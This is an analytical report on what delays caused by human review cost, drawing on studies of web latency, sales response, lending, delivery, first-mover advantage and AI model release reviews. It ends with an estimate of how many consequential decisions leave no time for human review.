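In most companies, the people who wait for a slow decision are customers. A shopper asking whether a lamp will fit, or a couple applying for a mortgage, may go elsewhere if the answer takes too long. Companies and researchers have measured the effects of delays ranging from a tenth of a second to several weeks. Hardly any of them measured the time a person spent deciding, so using their figures to argue against human review requires care.

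### Slow web pages

Google tested the effect of very short delays by slowing search results for one group of users and comparing them with a control group that got results at the normal speed. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reports that a 100-millisecond delay cut searches per user by 0.20% over four weeks, and a 400-millisecond delay cut them by 0.59% over six weeks. The effect of the longer delay grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the last three. For five weeks after Google removed that delay, the same users still searched 0.21% less than the control group.

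For somebody who searches four times a day, a 0.59% drop is about one fewer search every six weeks. Across all of Google's users, that may still be a lot of money. But Brutlag counted searches, not revenue, and gives no margins of error.

A more famous figure is that every 100 milliseconds of delay costs Amazon 1% of its sales. Companies that sell faster networks still repeat it as fact, as Graphiant does in *The 100 Millisecond Problem* (2026). According to Conductor's *Amazon study*, the figure comes from a slide that Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer, made for a Stanford class. The slide, in Linden's *Make Data Useful*, gives no sample size, duration or margin of error. In an earlier blog post, which *The Cost of Latency* quotes, Linden wrote that Amazon had delayed pages in steps of 100 milliseconds and that even very small delays caused "substantial and costly drops in revenue".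 So Amazon very probably ran the experiment, but nobody outside the company can check the 1%, and the test is about 20 years old.

The same slide lists a much larger effect at Google, a 20% drop in traffic from a half-second delay. In that experiment, Google showed 30 results per page instead of ten, and the longer page took 0.9 seconds to produce instead of 0.4. Users may have disliked the longer list. In later tests, when Google changed only the speed, a 400-millisecond delay had about a thirtieth of the effect. Linden (2009), in *New Google study on speed in search*, reports Brutlag's view that confounding factors such as the longer list probably explain the difference.

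All these tests measured how people react to waiting at a screen for a computer to respond, and the results don't extend to human review. At 1% per 100 milliseconds, a ten-second delay would eliminate all of Amazon's sales, yet customers routinely wait days for a company to approve something. The delays in the tests also had no benefit, since the servers were idle during the pause, whereas a reviewer might prevent a mistake.

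### Answering sales enquiries

Many sales teams aim to phone every new "lead", a person who has asked for a quote or more information, within five minutes. The advice comes largely from *The InsideSales.com/MIT Lead Response Management Study* (Elkington and Oldroyd, 2007), which covered about 15,000 leads at six companies. The odds of "qualifying" a lead, meaning that the customer agreed to enter the sales process, were 21 times as high when the first call came after five minutes as when it came after 30. Elkington ran InsideSales.com, which supplied the data and sold software for managing such calls. The study did not cover completed sales.

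A later, larger study, *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* (Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington, 2011), used 1.25 million leads at 42 companies. According to extracts published by SmartCompany, an Australian business site, companies that tried to reach a customer within an hour were nearly seven times as likely to have a meaningful conversation with a decision-maker as those that tried an hour later.

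Speed probably causes only part of this difference. Salespeople may call the most promising customers first. Someone who sends an enquiry at ten in the morning is more likely to get a quick call, and to be free to answer it, than someone who sends one at midnight. Companies that respond quickly may also be better at selling in other ways. A customer who misses the first call may still buy after the second.

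Musalem, Olivares and Yung (2023), in *Balancing Agent Retention and Waiting Time in Service Platforms*, offer better evidence from a car insurance call centre. Conversions fell by 31% when the first call came after 30 minutes instead of five. To check whether the wait itself was responsible, they used changes in how busy the centre was, which delay keen and lukewarm customers alike. The *Online Supplement for "Balancing Agent Retention and Waiting Time in Service Platforms"* covers about 66,000 quotes and shows almost no link between how busy the centre was and customers' likelihood of answering the phone, as predicted from their other characteristics. A 21-fold difference in odds would be a fall of about 95%. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the 31% is a better guide to lost sales.

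Suppose the insurer makes $200 on each policy and sells one to 5% of the people it calls after five minutes. Each quote is then worth $10 on average, and calling after 30 minutes instead costs the insurer $3.10 per quote. Nobody examines the quote during those extra 25 minutes, so the insurer can shorten the wait by having more agents available. Agents in this call centre work from home for piece rates, so extra ones add little to the wage bill. But among experienced agents, a 10% increase in the share of time they were busy was associated with a 33% fall in the number leaving each week. A centre that keeps many agents idle to answer quickly may therefore lose its best ones.

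In most companies the waits are far longer. Oldroyd and colleagues sent test enquiries to 2,241 US companies, of which 37% replied within an hour and 23% never replied. Those that replied within 30 days took 42 hours on average. The researchers' reasons for the delays include collecting enquiries from a database only once a day, salespeople who prefer to find their own customers, and rules for dividing leads fairly among agents, but not careful thought about the customer.

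For some products, even a wait of several hours seems to do no harm. In *Teleprospecting*, Dease (2012) describes a company selling telecommunications services to other businesses that cut its usual response time from about five hours to five minutes. After six months, the number of qualified leads was virtually the same, and each one took slightly more calls. The comparison covered only one company and had no control group, so other changes could have hidden a small benefit. Still, Dease offers a sensible explanation, which is that a business choosing a phone system will still need one a few hours later.

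AI systems can now answer many enquiries at once, but tests of them rarely isolate the effect of speed. In *Instant Answering in E-Commerce Buyer-Seller Messaging using Message-to-Question Reformulation* (2024), shoppers who got an instant automatic answer were more likely to buy within a week than those who waited for the seller to reply, but the answers themselves differed as well as their timing. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised test on 44,614 shoppers that compared an answer with no answer, since the control group got only a notice that customer service was unavailable. The retailer had been saving its limited staff for customers who had already bought something, so these shoppers had gone without answers because there were too few staff.

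### Loans that arrive a day later

A Mexican online lender created a good natural experiment on delay. It lent the equivalent of $75 to $150 for up to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 479%, and borrowers failed to repay about 27% of the loans. Applicants got preliminary approval in one online session. After some processing, an employee sent the loans to the bank in batches, two to four times a day. Applicants who just missed a batch waited about ten hours longer than those who just made it, roughly doubling the wait. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, so the two groups should have been much alike.

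*Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) compared the groups using 11,512 of these loans. The extra ten hours raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points, which cut defaults by 21%. The average first-time loan was about $89, so the delay saved the lender roughly $5 of principal on a loan of that size, or 50 cents per hour of waiting. Borrowers who had waited longer were no less likely to take another loan.

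The improvement came mainly from married borrowers whose money arrived the next day instead of the same day. Burlando and colleagues think the delay gave these borrowers time to reconsider an impulsive purchase or talk to their partner. The researchers found no sign that unreliable borrowers had dropped out, although cancelling meant contacting customer service, which few people did. The lender had already decided to lend, so nobody there used the ten hours to review anything.

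The result has some limits. The researchers had to infer when each batch closed, and the effect among first-time borrowers alone was not statistically significant. The borrowers also did not expect the delay. If the lender had advertised a 20-hour wait, some might have gone to a faster competitor.

A simple comparison of slow and fast loans at the same company gives the opposite result. Each extra hour was associated with a repayment rate 0.1 percentage points lower, perhaps because people who make mistakes in their applications wait longer and are also worse at repaying. The sales-response studies by Oldroyd and his co-authors make the same kind of simple comparison, which is another reason to distrust their very large estimates.

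### Orders on hold

A retailer that suspects fraud can hold an order for a day while somebody checks it. For an honest customer, the main effect is that the parcel arrives a day later, so studies of delivery times give a rough idea of what the hold costs. The American Marketing Association's *Is Faster Delivery Worth It for Your Firm's Bottom Line?* summarises research by Fisher, Gallino and Xu on a retailer whose deliveries took seven business days. Each day cut from the delivery time raised online sales by 1.45% on average.

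Other estimates are similar. In *The Nonlinear Impact of Promised Delivery Time on Online Purchasing*, which covers sales between businesses, promising delivery one day sooner raised demand by 1.82%, about as much as a 2.21% discount. Columbia Business School's *Delivery Time Battle*, which seems to describe an earlier version of that work, adds that customers mainly want faster delivery of the slowest items. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Sooner or Later?*, changed the delivery estimate an online photo retailer showed customers, but not the actual delivery speed. Promising delivery one day sooner raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%, but customers returned more products and were less likely to buy again.

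These figures allow a rough break-even calculation for review. Suppose an order is worth $100, of which $30 is profit, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends three minutes on it. If a one-day hold loses the retailer 1.45% of sales, the delay costs about 44 cents per order in lost profit, and the reviewer costs $3. A fraudulent order loses the retailer $70 in goods, so holding an order is worthwhile if the review has more than about a one in 20 chance of stopping a fraud. Wages make up nearly 90% of the cost of this review, and delay makes up the rest.

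A customer may resent an unexpected hold much more than a slow delivery the retailer announced beforehand. If the hold costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to about one in ten. The retailer can also shorten the hold without hurrying the reviewer, because the review takes only three minutes of that day.

### Mortgages

In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018) used data on nearly every US mortgage from 2010 to 2016 to compare lenders whose application process runs entirely online with all other lenders. The online lenders took about ten fewer days to get from application to closing, a reduction equal to a fifth of the average time. Their borrowers did not default more often. On mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, their default rate was about 25% lower than other lenders', even after the researchers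 allowed for differences between the loans.

The result is evidence against the suspicion that online lenders were faster because they checked less. That suspicion was plausible because they sold most of their loans, usually through government-backed programmes, and so had less reason than many lenders to worry about defaults. But the result does not show that faster decisions are better, since people who are comfortable applying for a mortgage online may be more reliable in ways the data don't capture.

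Online lenders probably saved most of their time on paperwork and queueing. Their software collects bank statements and tax records directly, instead of waiting for the borrower to send them one at a time, and flags missing documents. Human underwriters still take part. When applications doubled across the country, traditional lenders took 13.5 days longer per loan and online lenders took 7.5 days longer, which suggests that queues account for much of the difference.

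One of these lenders, Quicken Loans, could approve an application in as little as eight minutes. But the average online mortgage took around 40 days to close, so a fast approval saves little time by itself.

Suppose a lender earns $3,000 on a mortgage and loses $60,000 if the borrower defaults. An extra day of review that lowers the chance of default by half a percentage point saves $300 on average. Before counting the underwriter's wages, the extra day is profitable unless it drives away more than one customer in ten. That seems unlikely when the whole process takes six weeks, though it could happen if a seller has several buyers and wants the one whose loan is ready.

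### Job offers, insurance claims and new drugs

The same arithmetic applies to decisions that take weeks or months, though the numbers in these examples are invented. An employer choosing between candidates competes with other employers. If a good candidate gets a rival offer every four weeks on average and accepts the first one, an employer that waits a week loses her about 22% of the time. The two hours that the managers spend discussing her add only 0.3%. They can remove most of the risk by holding that discussion on the day of the interview.

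Insurance claims are different because the insurer keeps the money until it pays. On a $10,000 claim, a month's delay is worth about $42 to an insurer that earns 5% a year. The claimant, who may need a car to get to work, can lose much more. A slow insurer may eventually lose customers, but it has little reason to hurry on each claim unless the law or its contract penalises delay.

Both delays and wrong decisions about new drugs can lead to deaths. Suppose a regulator takes six months to review a drug, and each month of delay leads to 100 deaths on average. Suppose also that the review prevents a disaster for one drug in 40, and that each disaster would have killed 20,000 people. The review then prevents an average of 500 deaths per drug, but the delay causes 600. If the application spends four of the six months in a queue, and the regulator hires enough reviewers to eliminate the queue,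 the delay causes only 200 deaths and the review is clearly worthwhile.

### Losses per hour of delay

The table converts the measured effects to hourly rates where that makes sense. The last row uses the US patent office's own estimate.

| Delay | Source | Measured effect | Approximate rate | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, 0.1 to 0.4 seconds | Brutlag | 0.2–0.6% fewer searches | Does not extend to hours | A deliberate pause by a server |
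| Shopping page, 0.1 seconds | Linden | 1% fewer sales, with no published design | Does not extend to hours | A deliberate pause by a server |
| Insurance sales call, 5 to 30 minutes | Musalem and colleagues | 31% fewer conversions | 1.2% per minute within this range | Queueing |
| Business telecoms call, 5 minutes to 5 hours | Dease | Almost no change | About zero | Alerts, working hours and awkward software |
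| Small loan, 10 extra hours | Burlando and colleagues | 21% fewer defaults | A gain of 50 cents per hour on an $89 loan | Waiting for the next batch |
| Online order, one day | American Marketing Association | 1.45% fewer sales | 0.06% per hour | Delivery |
| Mortgage, 10 days | Fuster and colleagues | No extra defaults at faster lenders | Lost custom not measured | Mostly paperwork and queueing |
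| Patent, one week | USPTO | $35,000 | $210 per hour | Queueing |

At these rates, 15 minutes of human judgement would cost an online retailer about 0.015% of the affected sales and a patent applicant about $50. The car insurer would lose nearly a fifth of its conversions if the review delayed its first call to the customer. It could avoid most of that loss by calling at once and reviewing the application afterwards, before committing to the policy.

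## Whether moving first and deciding fast pays

A company that launches a new product late could lose most of a market if a rival launches first and keeps its customers for years, whereas a car insurer that calls back late loses one policy. Managers who worry about late launches often hear that they should enter new markets before anyone else and make big decisions quickly. These are separate pieces of advice, because a company can deliberate for a year and still be first if nobody else has thought of the product, or decide in a week to become the tenth to sell it. Human review could do damage by delaying the launch or by prolonging the decision.

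### How a first mover might keep its lead

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularised the term "first-mover advantage" in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a review of earlier research. They returned to the subject several times, including in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012). They argue that early entry pays only if something stops later companies from catching up.

A company that moves first can gain an advantage in four ways. It may develop technology that rivals can't copy, because it has patents, keeps secrets or has cut its costs through experience. It may take the best locations or suppliers, or become the brand that customers think of first. Its customers may find it expensive to switch once they have trained their staff on its product. Some products also become more useful as more people use them, so new customers choose the one that already has the most users.

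Later companies have advantages too. They can copy the technology, avoid the first company's mistakes and sell to customers who already understand the product. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from 1981 in which imitators reproduced patented innovations for about 65% of the original cost and copied 60% of them within four years. New technology can also make the first company's product obsolete.

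In some markets the first company to enter keeps a larger share. Among money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first entrant had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%.

### The pioneers that earlier studies missed

Much of the early evidence on moving first came from a large business survey in which pioneers had market shares of about 30%. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out that the survey covered only companies that had survived and let them classify themselves. 52% said they were among the pioneers of their market.

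Golder and Tellis instead used old magazines and books to identify the first company to sell each of 36 kinds of product. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed, meaning the original brand was no longer on sale. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, with failures counted as zero, and only 11% still led their markets. Among products launched after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. Leaving out the failures raises the average share to 19%, which explains about half of the difference from the survey.

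The companies that led each market when sales began to grow did much better than the pioneers. Only 8% failed and 53% still led, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. This comparison makes late entry look safer than it is, because Golder and Tellis selected companies that had already become leaders and so left out all the late entrants that never led.

The results also depend on how researchers define a market. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) presents Sony, which launched the Walkman in 1979, as a successful first mover in personal stereos. But Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic had sold one in 1970. They also treat Xerox as a late entrant, because 3M sold copiers nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the first to sell a plain-paper copier. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the number of pioneers that still led their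 markets from four of 36 to five, which hardly changes the conclusion.

How researchers measure success matters more. *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) compared 66 earlier statistical tests, 54 of which had favoured first movers. Tests were far more likely to find an advantage if they used market share rather than profit or survival, and also more likely if they ignored the companies' competitive strength. Tests that avoided all the questionable methods found an advantage no more often than would be expected by chance.

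VanderWerf and Mahon saw little sign that leaving out failed companies affected whether a test found a first-mover advantage. This seems to contradict Golder and Tellis, who showed that the advantage is much smaller when researchers count the failures, but both could be right because an advantage can shrink without disappearing.

Profit is a better measure of what a company wants than market share. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneers earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their costs were higher. Pioneers could avoid this later disadvantage if they had patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about competing products. Pioneering may well be worthwhile despite what the paper calls a long-run disadvantage, because at an interest rate of 8%, a dollar of profit in year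 13 is worth only about 37 cents today. Boulding and Christen also used the survey in which companies classified themselves, so their result is about early entrants more than true pioneers.

None of these studies can fully separate the effect of going first from the strengths of the companies that choose to do so. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. He thinks large companies should usually follow quickly after someone else has created the market. Small start-ups have less choice, because a large rival can outspend them once it enters.

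### When the pace of change protects the leader

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that a first mover's prospects depend on how fast the technology and the market change. Hoover sold its first upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had one. The company had decades to improve its product and find customers before the market became large. In a market that grows quickly, the first company can't serve everyone, which leaves room for competitors. If the technology also changes quickly, those competitors can sell something better. Zawya's article uses the same two factors to distinguish four situations:

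| | Market grows slowly | Market grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | A lasting lead is likely, as with Hoover | A company with strong marketing and production can keep its lead, as Sony did |
| **Technology changes quickly** | The first company faces years of losses and will probably not keep its lead | The first company is very vulnerable, as Netscape was in web browsers |

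*The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) tests whether moving first pays, using data on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries. Before 3G networks arrived, being first added 4.44 percentage points to an operator's profit margin, after allowing for its earlier profits. After 3G arrived, it added only 1.58 points. The advantage in market share fell much less, from 1.39 to 1.27 points. UCLA Anderson Review wrongly reports that both advantages disappeared. Being first may help more in mobile networks than in most industries, since each country had only two to five operators.

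*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports a similar pattern across 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later versions of the product were much better than early ones. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality.

Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before the first competitor arrived fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. Even in the later period, a one-week review before launch would have used up only about 0.6% of the average lead.

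### Whether companies that decide quickly do better

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight makers of small computers in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing very fast. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every top executive and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each company, such as whether to launch a product or change strategy. Four companies took six weeks to four months per decision, and the other four took six to 18 months.

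Sales at all four fast companies rose by at least 50% in the following year. Of the four slow companies, one went bankrupt, one lost 30% of its sales, one stagnated, and one recovered after it replaced its chief executive.

Eisenhardt found that executives who decided quickly considered more information and more options than slower ones, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. Executives at the fast companies tracked orders, cash and stock daily or weekly, and held an average of 2.5 regular meetings a week about operations. They also compared several options at once. A company she calls Zap needed money, so it negotiated with several possible partners while considering bank loans, venture capital and a share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second choice.

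The slow companies tended to examine one option at a time. One of them, "Presidential", spent nine months on a single product idea. When that idea collapsed, the executives had no alternative and needed another five months to find one. "Omicron" spent a year deciding whether to change its strategy and six more months deciding what the new strategy should be. A week-long review of the final proposal would have made little difference to either company.

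The fast companies had something like a reviewer. Their chief executives consulted the whole top team but relied mainly on one or two very experienced colleagues, who tested their ideas and warned them of problems. "Triumph" changed its strategy in six weeks. Even with an extra week for independent review, it would have taken less than a tenth as long as Omicron.

Eisenhardt herself calls the link between speed and performance "tenuous", since many other things affect how a company does. Her study also covered only eight companies. Her team judged speed partly from interviews with executives who knew how their company was doing, and executives at a failing company may be quicker to complain about slow decisions.

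Success may also cause speed. A company with plenty of money and rising sales has easier choices and probably fewer arguments about them. Two of the four fast companies, including Zap, were already profitable during the study, while all four slow companies were losing money. But the other two fast companies were also losing money, so success can't explain the whole pattern. Omicron's sales rose 50% after its new chief executive sped up decisions, though he made other changes too.

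Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, followed a much larger sample of 318 chief executives from 1996 to 2000. Companies that decided faster later had higher growth and profits. Because Baum and Wally measured speed before performance, it is harder to argue that success led to faster decisions. However, good managers might make a company both quick and profitable, in which case forcing a badly managed company to decide faster would not help it.

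Studies also conflict on whether speed makes decisions better or worse. *Fast and high quality decision making* notes that researchers have mostly studied speed and quality separately, so there is little theory about how a company can achieve both. The companies Eisenhardt studied suggest that preparation helps, because executives who already know the current figures and have compared the alternatives need less time when a decision becomes urgent.

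### What a few days of review cost an AI developer

Companies that develop the leading AI models compete in the kind of market where a first mover has the least protection. The number of customers is growing quickly, and the technology is improving quickly, with each generation of models usually much better than the last. A business that reaches a model through a standard software connection can often switch to a competitor's model with little work. Switching is harder if the business has signed a long contract or its employees depend on features that only one developer offers.

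A developer might still stay ahead by being first with each new generation. Samsung did this with memory chips. It earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had few competitors, and spent them on developing the next. For a company like this, even a short lead can be valuable.

Suppose an AI developer finishes a model 90 days before its closest rival and earns an extra $1 million for each day it is ahead. A three-day review before release costs it $3 million, or 3.3% of the lead's $90 million value. Ten reviewers paid $60 an hour add about $14,000. If withdrawing the model over a serious fault would cost $200 million, the review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of withdrawal by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

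AI developers sometimes overtake one another within weeks. If the lead lasts only 14 days, the same review uses up 21% of it. But the review still costs $3 million, because the developer loses three days of extra profit in either case. If g is the extra profit per day, T the length of the lead and d the length of the review, the delay costs

V(d) = g × min(d, T),

where min(d, T) is whichever of the two is shorter. A short lead makes the review look expensive as a share of the lead, mainly because the lead was not worth much to begin with.

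The delay does more harm if the first developer to release keeps many of its customers permanently. Suppose rivals release a comparable model at random, once every 90 days on average. The chance of a release during a three-day review is about 3.3%. If being first is worth ten percentage points of market share, as it was among money market funds, the developer loses a third of a point on average by waiting for the review. If rivals release one every 14 days on average, the chance rises to 19% and the average loss to nearly two points, which could be worth a great deal of money. However, a rival that is only two weeks behind may also release something better two weeks later, so the developer is unlikely to keep all ten points for long.

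If reviewing a model takes three days, each release is three days late, but the delays don't add up as long as engineers can start on the next model during the review. They do add up if engineers need the finished model to build its successor and can't use it until the review is over. After ten such models, the developer is a month behind.

Managers may drop review even when it does little competitive harm, because they overestimate the value of being first. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how internet companies in the 1990s raced to enter markets without considering what would protect their lead. The belief may be hard to change. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) describes experiments on how people acquire it from experience and examples, and how well it survives attempts to correct it. An AI developer deciding whether a three-day review would set it back too far could start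 by checking how many customers it gained the last time it was ahead, and how many stayed after a rival caught up.

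## What share of consequential decisions leave no time for human review

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of consequential decisions that leave no time for human review. By this report's calculation, the share in the United States is about 9% by number, 4% by the money at stake and 29% by deaths. These figures depend on several guesses, and the share by number could easily be as low as 3% or as high as 23%.

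The nearest published count is in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026), which studies AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. It compares 19 documented time limits, including those for double-clicking and entering a one-time login code, with the 567 to 730 milliseconds an agent needed to react. The agent had plenty of time whenever the limit was ten seconds or more. But most of these decisions are trivial, and a person can rarely review anything in ten seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* names some security decisions that can't wait for a person, such as slowing down a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords, but does not estimate how common they are.

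### What counts as one decision

Any estimate depends heavily on what counts as one decision. In a typical session with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the user gives about four instructions and each sets off around ten actions, which could count as four decisions or 40. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. At those rates, people would make 30% of all decisions in a session with two planning decisions and eight execution decisions, and 60% if those numbers were reversed.

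Including stock exchange orders would distort a count of decisions much more. Traders may send the London exchange as many as 6.4 billion orders and cancellations a year. A person could not review them in time, but hardly any of them are consequential on their own.

Measuring by money causes a similar problem. If races make up as large a fraction of trading elsewhere as in London, roughly $25 trillion of shares were traded in races worldwide in 2018, for profits of about $4.8 billion. The profits are a better measure of what was at stake, because a trader who buys a share at a slightly wrong price still owns something worth nearly what it cost.

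A bank can refund a payment it wrongly approved, but some harm, such as a death in a crash, can't be reversed. Counting deaths therefore gives a lot of weight to driving and medicine and almost none to trading.

### Fifteen kinds of decision

The table compares the decision window with the time a competent review takes. The last column shows what would happen if every window were a tenth as long and review times stayed the same. The review times for drugs and mergers follow official US timetables, and the others are assumptions.

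| Decision | Window | Basis for the window | Review time | Latency-bound? | With a tenth of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an order in a trading race | Under a millisecond | London exchange data | 1 second | Yes | Yes |
| Fire at a sea-skimming missile | About 10 seconds | Worked example, allowing two shots | 15 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Isolate a laptop during an intrusion | 29 minutes on average | CrowdStrike | 15 minutes | In fast attacks | Yes |
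| Cut off a faulty power line | 0.1 seconds | Assumption | Several seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Brake for a pedestrian | 1–2 seconds | Assumption | Several seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Block a suspicious card payment | A few seconds | Assumption | 3 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Triage or diagnose a patient | Minutes to weeks | Assumption | 5 minutes to an hour | In some emergencies | In more cases |
| Grant a mortgage | About 40 days | Fuster and colleagues | A few hours | No | No |
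| Hire an employee | 4 weeks | Assumption | 2 hours | No | No |
| Decide a claim for food aid | 30 days | US federal deadline | 1 hour | No | No |
| Choose a supplier for a large government contract | 6 months | Assumption | 1 month | No | Yes |
| Approve a new drug | 5 years | Assumption, half of a ten-year patent life | 10 months | No | Yes |
| Clear a merger | 1 year | Assumption | 1 month, longer in hard cases | No | In hard cases |
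| Sentence an offender | 3 months | Assumption | 2 days | No | No |
| Decide whether to go to war | Days or more | Assumption | At least a day | Not usually | Often |

Five of the 15 decisions leave no time for human review, and two more leave none in some cases. Card payments are too fast to review but seldom consequential, since most are small and banks can refund them. A decision to go to war leaves no time for review mainly when a leader fears an incoming nuclear attack.

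An automated decision may still leave time for human review. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for business accounts controlled by intruders. The final step takes 21 milliseconds, but an AI agent's review of the evidence takes 175 seconds on average. People check only the accounts where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business. A decision that can wait three minutes for software can probably wait for a quick human review too. Reviewers' wages and the number of accounts are more likely reasons than speed for leaving people out.

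### The estimate by number

The number of slow consequential decisions is hard to estimate because nobody records most of them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job requirements represented about 148.7 million workers in 2025. If one in ten of them makes one consequential decision a week that can wait for review, that is about 740 million decisions over 50 working weeks.

Most of the latency-bound decisions are probably in driving. US police record roughly 6 million crashes a year. If drivers narrowly avoid nine crashes for each one that happens, they face about 60 million emergencies. Suppose that medicine, power grids, cybersecurity and industry add another 15 million urgent decisions. The latency-bound share is then

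75 million / (75 million + 740 million) = 9%.

If either of the two totals is wrong by a factor of three, the share could be from 3% to 23%. If both are wrong by that much in opposite directions, it could be from 1% to 48%. The calculation also leaves out slow decisions that people make outside work, such as buying a house. Including them would lower the share.

The share depends even more on which decisions are counted. Adding the orders and cancellations from one exchange as busy as London's would raise it from 9% to about 90%, and leaving out driving would lower it to 2%. The figure without driving is worth considering because nobody now reviews a driver's decision to brake, so a self-driving car replaces the driver without removing a review step.

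### The estimates by money and by deaths

If a mistake in a driving emergency costs $5,000 in repairs, and a mistake in any of the other decisions costs $20,000 on average, then about $600 billion is at stake in latency-bound decisions and $14.8 trillion in slow ones. Latency-bound decisions therefore account for about 4% of the money at stake.

The average loss from a slow decision is the most uncertain of these figures, because a few bad mergers or investments can lose billions. Tripling that average lowers the latency-bound share to about 1%, and cutting it to a third raises the share to 11%. Including the $4.8 billion that traders make from races worldwide hardly changes the share, but counting all $25 trillion of the stock they trade in races as money at stake would raise it to 63%.

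The calculation for deaths counts actual deaths rather than everything that could have gone wrong. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and all of these deaths are counted as leaving no time for review. Estimates of deaths from medical error vary widely, so this calculation assumes 150,000, a tenth of them in emergencies that left no time for a second opinion. Together, that makes 55,000 of 190,000 deaths, or 29%. The share would be 50% with 50,000 deaths from medical error and 22% with 250,000.

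Many fatal crashes follow from an earlier choice, such as driving too fast or after drinking. If that is true of half the road deaths, and those deaths count as the result of slow decisions, the share falls from 29% to 18%. Including deaths from slow decisions about pollution, drug safety or war would lower it further.

However, one very rare decision could outweigh everything else. Suppose that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a leader launches nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, and that the resulting war kills 100 million people. That adds an average of 100,000 deaths a year and raises the latency-bound share from 29% to 53%. If the chance is one in 100, the share is nearly 90%. Nobody knows the probability, so any estimate that includes nuclear war depends mostly on a guess.

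### If windows shrink tenfold

The table suggests that shorter windows would affect the largest decisions more than the most common ones. A lender with four days instead of 40 could still spend a few hours on a mortgage application, but a drug regulator with six months instead of five years could not complete a ten-month review. Some of the slowest decisions also have very long reviews.

Suppose that a tenfold cut made a fifth of the slow decisions latency-bound, and that these accounted for half of the money at stake in slow decisions and a quarter of the deaths. The shares would change as follows:

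| Measure | Central estimate | Range when one assumption changes | With windows a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consequential decisions | 9% | 2–23% | 27% |
| Money at stake | 4% | 1–11% | 52% |
| Deaths, without nuclear war | 29% | 18–50% | 47% |

The ranges don't cover the results of counting every trading order or all the money that changes hands. The last column is especially uncertain. The share by number would be 18% if only a tenth of the slow decisions became latency-bound, and 40% if a third did.

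Organisations could also prevent part of the increase by speeding up their reviews. If much of a ten-month drug review is spent waiting in a queue, a regulator with more staff might finish in six months. But it is much harder to cut a review that already takes one person fifteen minutes to three minutes.

### Why felt time pressure is different

Surveys of working conditions provide a weak check on these figures. In 2023, machinery, equipment or software controlled the workload of 2.2% of US workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). The share was 61.2% among packaging-machine operators and below 0.5% among healthcare practitioners and technicians. The overall figure is close to the 2% estimate that excludes driving, mostly by coincidence, because the survey measures who or what sets the pace of a job, not how long a decision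 can wait. It also misses decisions that machines already make without a worker.

People who make large decisions often control their own time. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 percent of workers had a self-paced workload in 2025* (2026), 88.5% of managers and 41.9% of legal workers set their own pace within general guidelines. Only 3.5% of healthcare practitioners and 3.4% of protective service workers did so, probably because patients and emergencies need a prompt response. This fits the idea that latency-bound decisions are more common in medicine than in management. But other people set the pace for most workers, 76.0% in 2024 according to the Bureau's *Civilian workers*, and a colleague's request usually allows more time for a response than a machine does.

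The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that 53.5% of workers, including more than 95% of software developers, could pause their work in 2025. A developer who can take a break can probably wait a few minutes for a colleague's opinion. Being unable to pause does not necessarily rule out review, since a nurse who can't leave a ward may still have an hour to decide about a particular patient.

Many workers face strict deadlines but still have time to think about each decision. Among US judges, 74% have strict deadlines every day and 89% say their decisions have very important results, according to *Judges, Magistrate Judges, and Magistrates*, a page in the US government's occupational database, O*NET OnLine. A judge who must rule by five o'clock is under pressure but may have had all day to think about the case.

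Packaging-machine operators work at a tighter pace, but their decisions usually matter less. In O*NET OnLine's *Packaging and Filling Machine Operators and Tenders*, 69% say it is extremely important to the job that equipment sets the pace, while 29% say their decisions have very important results. Still, 22% say a mistake that is hard to correct would have extremely serious results, compared with 35% of judges.

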